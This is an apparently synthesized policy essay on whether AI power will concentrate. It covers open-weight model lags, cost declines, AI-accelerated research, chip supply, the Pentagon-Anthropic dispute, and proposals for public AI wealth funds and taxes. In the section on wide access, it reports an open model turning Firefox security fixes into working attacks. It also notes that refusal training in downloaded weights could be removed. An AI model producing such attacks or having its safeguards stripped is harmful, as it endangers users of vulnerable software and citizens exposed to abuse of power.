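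Other measurements give longer lags. *How far behind are open models?* put the gap at four to six months on tests with published questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones, possibly because developers train on published questions, intentionally or not. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of computer tasks. But in a ranking based on more than 17,500 real user sessions, it came first among open-weight models and only thirteenth overall. Three months may therefore underestimate the lag in everyday work.

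It is also unclear whether open models are catching up with closed ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows the gap shrinking from nearly ten months in December 2024 to two to three and a half months in mid-2026, whereas *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest in January 2025. DeepSeek released a much stronger model that January, so a trend measured from December 2024 can look quite different from one measured from January 2025.

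### What falling prices spread

People who cannot train a model can still use one if it is cheap enough. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measures the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) calculates that this is four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing. If AI costs keep falling at this rate, a job that takes $1,000 of computing today would take about $77 in a year and $6 in two.

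Open-weight models are only part of the reason. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, points out that the leading companies' models also get cheaper to run at any given level of performance, so free models threaten them less than one might expect. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, says that Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as GPT-6.1 Sol, one of OpenAI's cheaper models.

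The 13-fold fall applies to a fixed level of performance. It brings last year's best model within almost everyone's reach, but this year's best may be as expensive as ever. For many purposes, last year's model is enough. A tenant who wants to understand her lease is no worse off if her landlord has a better system. But if they go to court against each other, the outcome may depend on whose system is better, and political power usually depends on relative advantage in the same way.

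### When the leader speeds up

A leading company might use AI to improve its AI and pull away from its competitors. This may have begun at Anthropic. METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on clearly defined tasks. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

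The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the test scores, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

Suppose the leading model gains 2 points a month on some scale of ability and open-weight models are three months behind, so the gap is 6 points. Now suppose the leader's pace doubles each year. The table shows how the gap changes if open-weight models speed up enough to stay three months behind, and how it changes if they keep gaining 2 points a month.

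| End of year | Leader's monthly gain during the year | Gap if open models stay three months behind | Gap if open models keep their old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 points | 6 points | 6 points (3 months) |
| 2 | 4 points | 12 points | 30 points (7.5 months) |
| 3 | 8 points | 24 points | 102 points (13.5 months) |

Even if the lag stays constant, the gap in ability quadruples in two years. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, differed by roughly 8 points on Epoch AI's index. If AI progresses fast enough, three months could separate a system that helps researchers from one that replaces them.

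Other developers can also use AI in their research, but only the AI available to them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could conclude that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.) Including the company's unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Axios reported in November 2026 that both Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than those they sold, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only.

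Raschka's figure of 93 days starts from a model's public release, so it leaves out any private lead. If companies' internal models were three months ahead of their public ones, the real lag would be about six months. A small group planning to seize power would care about that private lead, and outsiders would struggle to measure it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable precaution if faster progress is dangerous, and it also protects Anthropic's lead.

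### What a free model does not give away

Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page, but hardly anyone can run it at home. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and even a heavily compressed copy takes up about 1.4 terabytes, far too much for an ordinary graphics card. Most users will rent computing power from somebody else, who can raise the price or cut them off. Users can protect themselves by moving the model to another data centre, but only if one has spare capacity.

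AI models spread much more easily than computing power, as a comparison of China and the United States shows. China makes the best open-weight models but has far less computing capacity. Epoch AI's November 2026 article *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* estimated that one of the country's largest AI data centres had only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and even its best chips use more energy for the same work.

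Comparing two sites cannot establish the ratio between two countries, but other evidence also suggests that limited access to chips holds China back. In the October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart reports that China is more vulnerable than the United States to disruptions in chip supply, and that trade data suggest about $3 billion worth of chips were smuggled into China through Malaysia. If two countries had equally good models but one had fourteen times the computing power, it could run fourteen times as many copies, enough to do fourteen times as much research or watch fourteen times as many people.

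Competition between models might therefore only move the profits to other companies. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible 2045 in which the world produces $672 trillion a year, about six times today's output. Four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, but competition holds their profit margins to 1%, like an American grocer's, so each earns only $100 billion. Most of the benefit goes to customers, and wealth inequality may even fall. But suppose all four depended on one chip maker, which could raise its prices until a tenth of their combined revenue became its own profit. It would earn $4 trillion a year, ten times the four companies' combined profit. Goldstein and Salib accept that a company at another layer of the industry might capture the gains, and that the markets for chips and cloud computing are more concentrated than the market for models.

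Free access to a model also does not give people a share of what it helps produce. If every chair workshop could download software to run its robots, no AI company would make much money from chairs, and chairs would be cheap. But the owners of the workshops and robots would still be the ones selling them. An assembler who had lost their job could download the same software but would have no robots to use it with.

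The supply of free models also depends on a few companies continuing to release them. Moonshot could keep its next model to itself, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. People would still have the old one, but it would fall further behind every month. Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

### Whether companies or governments give the orders

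Even if a few companies controlled the best models, a government might control the companies. The most direct test of this so far is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The company asked for assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work.

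The courts have disagreed about whether the government could do this. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a November 2026 note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

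The Pentagon has good reason to worry that a company could, in the middle of a war, change or switch off software the military relies on, and nobody elected Anthropic's managers. But the majority's reasoning could also apply to a company that trained its models to refuse unlawful orders, and such training is one of the more promising protections against a coup. If the power to restrain its models counts against a supplier, suppliers have a reason to give up that power.

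The dispute did not prevent Anthropic's record stock market listing in November, but it showed that one company's refusal has limited effect. A government that dislikes a supplier's conditions can go to a less restrictive competitor, or run an open-weight model, whose developer cannot control how anyone uses it. Competition among AI companies protects customers from high prices, but it also makes it easier for a government to find a company that will do what it wants.

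In other respects the government has asked for very little. On 29 September, four days after the ruling, AI companies signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. According to Reuters' December 2026 report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

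Auditors could make it harder for a company to hide a dangerous model or a secret loyalty built into one. Their effectiveness will depend largely on what they are allowed to see and whom they tell, especially as the companies will be hiring them. The six companies do not include Amazon, which makes the best American open-weight model, or any Chinese developer.

In the Pentagon case the government wanted fewer limits on its own use of AI, and in the accord it settled for voluntary limits on the companies. Together these suggest that the government will insist on its own terms for military use and leave most other decisions to the companies. That division suits both the government and the companies, and it gives the public little control over either.

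Goldstein and Salib would leave the market alone for now. They think a few leading companies with fast followers may be close to ideal, because the leaders earn enough to pay for innovation but cannot overcharge for long. They judge the market by prices, quality and innovation, but in their own 2045 scenario, AI companies are immensely powerful despite tiny profit margins.

### The dangers of wide access

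Spreading AI widely would make it harder for anyone to dominate, but it would also give capable systems to people who want to do harm. For example, the makers of the Firefox web browser publish the code for each security fix before most users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports that GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each, and that the attacks needed only one click from the victim.

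A company that sells access to a closed model can watch for such use, block the customer and correct the model. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this once people have downloaded it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attacks and reduced it before releasing the weights. But someone with the weights, some computing power and suitable examples can try to train the ability back in.

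Safeguards against the abuse of power have the same weakness. A developer could train an open-weight model to refuse to help with a coup or to spy on dissidents, but a government that downloaded it could try to remove the refusal. If it succeeded, a dictator whose country had no AI industry could have obedient machines without any company's permission. Citizens could download the model as well, but they would have far fewer computers to run it on.

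Wide access also makes it harder to organise restraint among developers. Three companies might agree to delay a dangerous kind of system, but thirty probably could not, and one defector would be enough to spoil the agreement.

The lag between closed and open models can help defenders. If a closed model finds a new kind of software flaw three months before open models can, its developer can warn the software's maintainers and give them time to fix it. Browser makers could also shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. The lag is useful for software because a company can update millions of computers in a few days. It would help much less against a new pathogen, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes far longer than three months.

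## Whether public ownership or a dividend would last

Anyone can download a free AI model, but this gives them no income and no say in what the largest AI companies do. In 2026 American politicians and AI companies proposed giving the public shares in those companies. Some proposals would only pay the public, while others would also give someone votes to cast on the public's behalf.

### Half of every large AI company

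The most ambitious proposal is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the US Senate on 18 June. It would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips, large AI models or advanced robots. Each would pay a tax in new shares, enough to give a public fund half the company. A company with 100 million shares, for example, would issue another 100 million and give them to the fund. Existing owners would keep their shares, but each share would be worth about half as much. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*.

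The fund would receive half of every class of share, including any that give founders extra votes. A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the fund's votes and choose its directors. These directors could put workers' welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block a decision but not force one through.

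The president would appoint the commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from lists that the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House draw up. No more than four could belong to the same party, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. If one party held the presidency and both houses of Congress, it would choose every commissioner, though at least three would have to come from outside the party.

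*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from Sanders's office, describes the tax as "one-time", but this is true only of shares that exist when the tax begins. Whenever a company later sold $1 billion of new shares to investors, it would have to give the fund another $1 billion worth. The same would apply when it paid employees in shares. Established companies could avoid much of this by borrowing or reinvesting their profits, but a young company that relied on investors' money would find it harder to grow.

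### Where $1,000 a person would come from

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations, and that a 5% dividend could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million people. But the fund would need a source for that much cash each year.

One source is company dividends. Large American companies typically pay out a little over 1% of their market value each year. At 1.2%, the fund would receive $84 billion, or about $250 a person. Even that may be optimistic, because OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable, as Munis (2026) points out in *Make AI work for ordinary people*. To supply the full $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, since private shareholders would own the other half.

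The fund could also raise cash by selling shares, but it would lose votes. If it sold 5% of its remaining shares each year, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years. The bill prohibits any payout that would require selling shares.

Share prices might also fall if investors expected the commission to put other goals ahead of profit. A fall of 30% would reduce the payment to about $720. Sanders told reporters that the public could not lose money because it would get the shares free. That is true of the government, but anyone who had come to rely on the payment would lose income.

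Congress would also have to approve the payment each year, and could spend the money on health care, education or housing instead. A future Congress could therefore stop the cheques without repealing the law.

To pay everyone $20,000 a year at the same 5% rate, the fund would need to be worth about $136 trillion, more than nineteen times the estimate. The payments would at first supplement wages, and could replace them only if AI companies became many times more valuable.

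### Smaller stakes

Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman had been pitching a government stake to the Trump administration well before Sanders announced his plan. Altman and Sanders met in June. According to Munis, Altman agreed that the public should own shares in AI companies but could not support a 50% stake.

Quartz (2026) described a plan by Altman and his colleagues for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other large AI companies to each give 5% of their shares to a fund like the one that pays Alaskans a dividend from oil. It was unclear whether the other companies would agree, and the plan might need an act of Congress. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported in July that talks were at a very early stage.

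President Trump told reporters in June that a stake would make Americans partners in AI and "make 'em rich", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). People involved were discussing stakes of 1–5%. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculated that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. That is about $176 per American, and a 5% payout would give each person less than $9 a year. Trump's cabinet disagreed about what to do with the shares. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use them for Trump Accounts, new federal investment accounts for children.

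In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed opening accounts of this kind to young adults and to workers in jobs exposed to AI, and eventually to everyone of working age. Shares in AI companies could provide some of the money. Anthropic wants the accounts to start before many people lose their jobs, because investments take time to grow. At a return of 7% a year, $1,000 becomes about $2,000 after ten years and $7,600 after thirty, so an account would do little for someone who lost her job soon after it opened.

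The framework has more measures for when unemployment reaches 10%, and for an "unprecedented" level above that. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic is not ready to recommend specific policies for the worst case, although it is studying basic income, wealth funds, and taxes on capital gains, consumption and AI use. Sanders's bill cites Anthropic as having proposed a sovereign wealth fund. But in an earlier collection of policy ideas that included such funds, Anthropic wrote that the proposals did not necessarily represent its positions.

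The payments in this table assume that each scheme covers the same companies as Sanders's bill, worth $14 trillion in total, and pays out 5% of its value a year.

| Proposal | Public stake | Who would cast the votes | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | 50% | Federal commission | $1,030 |
| OpenAI's plan | 5% | Not specified | $103 |
| White House discussions | 1–5% | Not specified | $21–$103 |
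| Anthropic's accounts | Not specified | Not specified | Depends on the deposits |

Sanders's bill had no cosponsors when he introduced it, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first. In October, *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) still described an AI wealth fund as an idea in circulation. Leddy quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute as saying that no formal federal fund exists and that the president cannot create one by executive order.

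The federal government already owns shares in companies in other industries, such as steel and chips. Fortune (2026) reported in July that these stakes lacked the supervision that Congress had imposed on the 2008 bank rescue, including a special inspector general and an oversight panel. The rescue fund's inspector general had found even that supervision insufficient. Sanders's commission, by contrast, would have to publish, at least once a quarter, every vote it cast.

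### What would still raise money under full automation

Growiec and colleagues compare these ideas with other ways of sharing AI's gains. Since they expect physical capital to earn nearly all income under full automation, they think a policy can work in the long run only if it reaches that income. For example, today's economy might have an income of 1,000, with 600 going to wages, 300 to physical capital and 100 to AI software. After full automation, it might have an income of 10,000, with 9,800 going to physical capital and 100 to each of the others. A 20% tax would then raise:

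| What the government taxes | Revenue today | Revenue under full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 120 | 20 |
| AI software | 20 | 20 |
| Physical capital | 60 | 1,960 |

This is why Growiec and colleagues think a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, would be useful at first but eventually raise little. In the short run it might reduce inequality more than a tax on capital would, because so few people own the leading models.

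How much a tax on AI would raise depends on what it covers. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes adding a percentage to the price that customers pay for tokens. That price includes the cost of renting chips, so if 95 cents of every dollar went to the owners of the chips and 5 cents to the owner of the software, a 10% tax would still raise 10 cents. But the proposal would exempt AI that businesses use to make something else, so the tax would miss most of an automated factory. It also doesn't solve the problem of people who run a model on their own computers.

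A token tax does have an advantage for countries without big data centres, because each country would tax the AI used by customers there, wherever the computers are. Cloud companies would check the number of tokens that AI companies reported.

Other taxes have different weaknesses. Nobody can move land abroad, so a tax on it is hard to avoid, but Trammell and Patel put natural resources at only about 5% of world income. A 20% tax on that income would raise only 1% of world income, unless resources became much more valuable. A tax on consumption discourages investment less than a tax on capital, but it would raise less if AI companies spent most of their income on more chips and robots, because that spending is not consumption.

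Growiec and colleagues also discuss a proposal for the government to limit the number of robots and chips, auction permits to build them, and pay the proceeds to citizens. This would work much like a tax on capital but would be harder to evade, because companies would pay before they build.

A cash payment would also have to grow with income from capital. If the government fixed the total payment at 60 in the example, it would fall from 6% of national income to 0.6%. Grants of shares grow automatically, but only for people who keep them, so Growiec and colleagues say that people should not be able to sell or accumulate them. In the early 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed money and sold their vouchers cheaply, and a small group ended up owning much of Russian industry. Anthropic's accounts, from which people could withdraw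 money to retrain or move house, would be less vulnerable to this problem, but the workers who needed the money soonest would end up owning the least.

### When a tax on capital falls on workers

Albrecht objects that as long as employers still need workers, a tax on capital also reduces wages, because owners invest less and each worker has less equipment.

In an economy with an output of 300, of which 200 goes to workers and 100 to capital, the effect can be large. The table assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, and owners who keep cutting investment until their return after tax is back to its old level:

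| Tax on capital income | Output | Wages | Tax revenue | Wages plus revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 20% | 268 | 179 | 18 | 197 |
| 50% | 212 | 141 | 35 | 177 |

Workers would be worse off even if the government gave them all the tax revenue. This is a pessimistic case, because it could take decades for investment to fall this far. Some profits also come from having few competitors, and taxing those discourages investment much less.

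The objection weakens as machines replace people. Once a machine can do everything a worker does, more machines no longer raise her pay, so a tax that leaves fewer of them does not lower it. A person without capital then gains from the tax. A very high rate could still slow growth, but probably not by much if returns were as high as *AI industrial takeoff* suggests. A 50% tax on a return of 100% would leave investors with 50%, at least ten times the 3–5% that Albrecht thinks savers want.

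A heavy tax on capital could therefore hurt workers now but be their main source of income later. A government could deal with this by passing a law that sets a low rate at first and raises it as labour's share of income falls.

### What happened in Alaska and Norway

Whichever policy a country chose, later governments would have to keep paying. Alaska has paid almost every resident, including children, a yearly dividend from oil since 1982. The money comes from the Alaska Permanent Fund, which receives at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties under a constitutional amendment that voters approved in 1976. Legislators can spend what the fund earns but not the principal.

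Alaskans have defended the fund. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% rejected a plan to spend some of its earnings on state government. The state constitution protects the fund but not the dividend. When oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 payment roughly in half, and the following year Alaska's supreme court ruled that legislators had to approve the dividend annually. A 2018 law lets the state draw about 5% of the fund's value each year but doesn't set how much of this goes to residents.

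Sanders's bill lists what Alaskans received under this system: $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The payment fell by 70% in three years, although the fund did not shrink. The old formula, which is still in state law, would have paid more than $3,000 in 2025. Alaska has no income tax, and legislators chose to spend most of the money on schools and other services. Sanders's bill has the same weakness as Alaska's system, because it too would let legislators decide the payment each year.

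Norway's government puts its oil income into a fund that invests only abroad, and spends part of the returns on public services rather than sending payments to citizens. Since 2001 governments have followed a guideline that limits this spending to the fund's expected return, set at 4% a year at first and 3% since 2017. They spent more than the limit during the pandemic, but parties of the left and right have mostly kept to it, though the constitution doesn't require them to.

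Both funds began with money from resources that the government already owned or controlled, as DeHaven points out, whereas Sanders would take shares from private owners. Norway's fund also spreads its money over thousands of foreign companies, while an AI fund would put nearly all its money into a few American companies that the US government also regulates.

Neither state shows what would happen if people had no other income. Most Alaskans have jobs, so a smaller dividend is an annoyance for many of them. People who depended entirely on the dividend would probably fight harder to keep it, but they could not strike or threaten to move away and pay their taxes elsewhere.

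### A government that profits from AI

The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author share Sanders's aims but doubt that public ownership would achieve them. In Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, they argue that a government with shares in AI companies would want the shares to rise, so it would have a reason to weaken regulation, limit competition and encourage people to use AI even where it was unsuitable. If a risky new model would add 10% to the value of Sanders's fund, releasing it would be worth about $100 a year to every American.

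Schneier and his co-author use Norway as a warning, arguing that its fund has not made oil companies greener and that dependence on oil has discouraged the government from acting on climate change. The fund is a weak example because it owns only a small part of any company. Equinor, the Norwegian oil company, is a better one. The state directly owns about two-thirds of its shares, which gives it a majority of the votes, yet Equinor still produces mainly oil and gas.

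AI companies may have noticed the same incentive. Schneier and his co-author think the companies' owners expect to get back more in favourable policies than they give up in shares. Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) that the companies may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and failure to make a profit. Sanders's bill would forbid the fund from rescuing a failing AI company, but Congress could still rescue one with other money.

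Schneier and his co-author instead propose raising money through taxes, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on the energy that data centres use. They also want public institutions to build their own AI, as the Swiss did with Apertus, to give people an alternative to private companies. Apertus performs much worse than the best private models.

Taxes would not completely remove the conflict of interest. The federal government already taxes corporate profits at 21%, so it gains when AI companies earn more. A tax on energy would give it a reason to want data centres to use more electricity. But a broad tax would not make its income depend so heavily on a few companies, so it would have less reason to protect them from competitors.

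In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer objects to government stakes of any size. He thinks that officials would end up acting like central planners, deciding which companies deserve support and which technologies they should develop, and that innovation would suffer. He too prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

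This is a stronger argument against Sanders's commission, which would have directors on every board, than against a 5% stake without votes. Thierer worries that officials would use even a small stake to pressure companies. Officials can do that without owning shares, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. A law that barred the government from voting its shares or using them in negotiations would address much of his concern, but it would also remove the public's only direct influence over the companies.

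### Who would defend the payment

AI companies are offering to share money that they could later try to keep. Andrew Hall, the political scientist who writes Free Systems, thinks such offers cannot produce a lasting settlement. He argues that the New Deal, the American reforms of the 1930s, resulted from pressure by strikers and popular movements, and that Britain's post-war welfare state followed wartime mobilisation and mass union organisation. In his view, AI companies are making an offer before the public has decided what it wants, and if many people lost their jobs, they would demand much more than a wealth fund, perhaps including bans on AI in some industries.

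Alaska's dividend is an exception to this pattern, because its main champion was Governor Jay Hammond rather than a mass movement. Hammond wanted residents to have a personal reason to protect the fund from politicians, and residents came to support the dividend once they received it. Hall may be wrong that a settlement can't begin as an offer from above, but Alaska's experience supports his larger point that people need some power to keep it. Legislators could not raid the fund without residents' votes, and residents protected the fund much better than they protected the size of the payment.

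Hall suggests laws that would require AI companies to share profits and compensate workers only if unemployment rose to a certain level. Companies might be more willing to accept such a law while they thought unemployment was unlikely to rise that far, and the country would avoid acting on a mistaken forecast.

Unemployment could be the wrong indicator, though, because it doesn't count people who have stopped looking for work. It was 4.3% shortly before Anthropic published its framework in June (Fortune, 2026), and the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected only 6% even with rapid AI progress. The policies Anthropic proposes for 10% unemployment might therefore never begin, however many people left the labour force. Anthropic also recommends watching wages, labour force participation and labour's share of income, and a law could make any of these the condition for starting the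 policies.

### Acting before workers lose their leverage

Irwin and colleagues argue that governments should tax AI before they lose their reasons to look after their people. Workers can still strike, and governments still depend on taxing their wages.

AI may make it harder for workers to organise long before full automation. In The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?*, Paolo Natali describes a software engineer who was proud to have become an "AI manager". Natali thinks such workers seldom see themselves as labour until they lose their jobs, and by then they have no colleagues to form a union with. He wants displaced workers to own part of the capital that replaced them.

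Acting early has drawbacks, as Albrecht's objection shows, and Hall opposes radical policies until the country needs them. But a government could now create the accounts and the tax, set the conditions for raising the tax, and keep the rate low until they are met. A later government could still repeal these measures, but it would probably find it easier to reduce a yearly payment from a federal fund, as Alaska's legislators did with the state's dividend, than to take away shares that every voter held in their own name.

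In 1960 the American West Coast dockworkers' union agreed to let employers mechanise the ports in return for about $29 million over five and a half years, to pay for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. The union could get this because employers still needed its members to unload ships. The employers soon saved far more than they had paid, but the union had accepted a fixed sum instead of a share of the savings, so its members had no claim on the rest.
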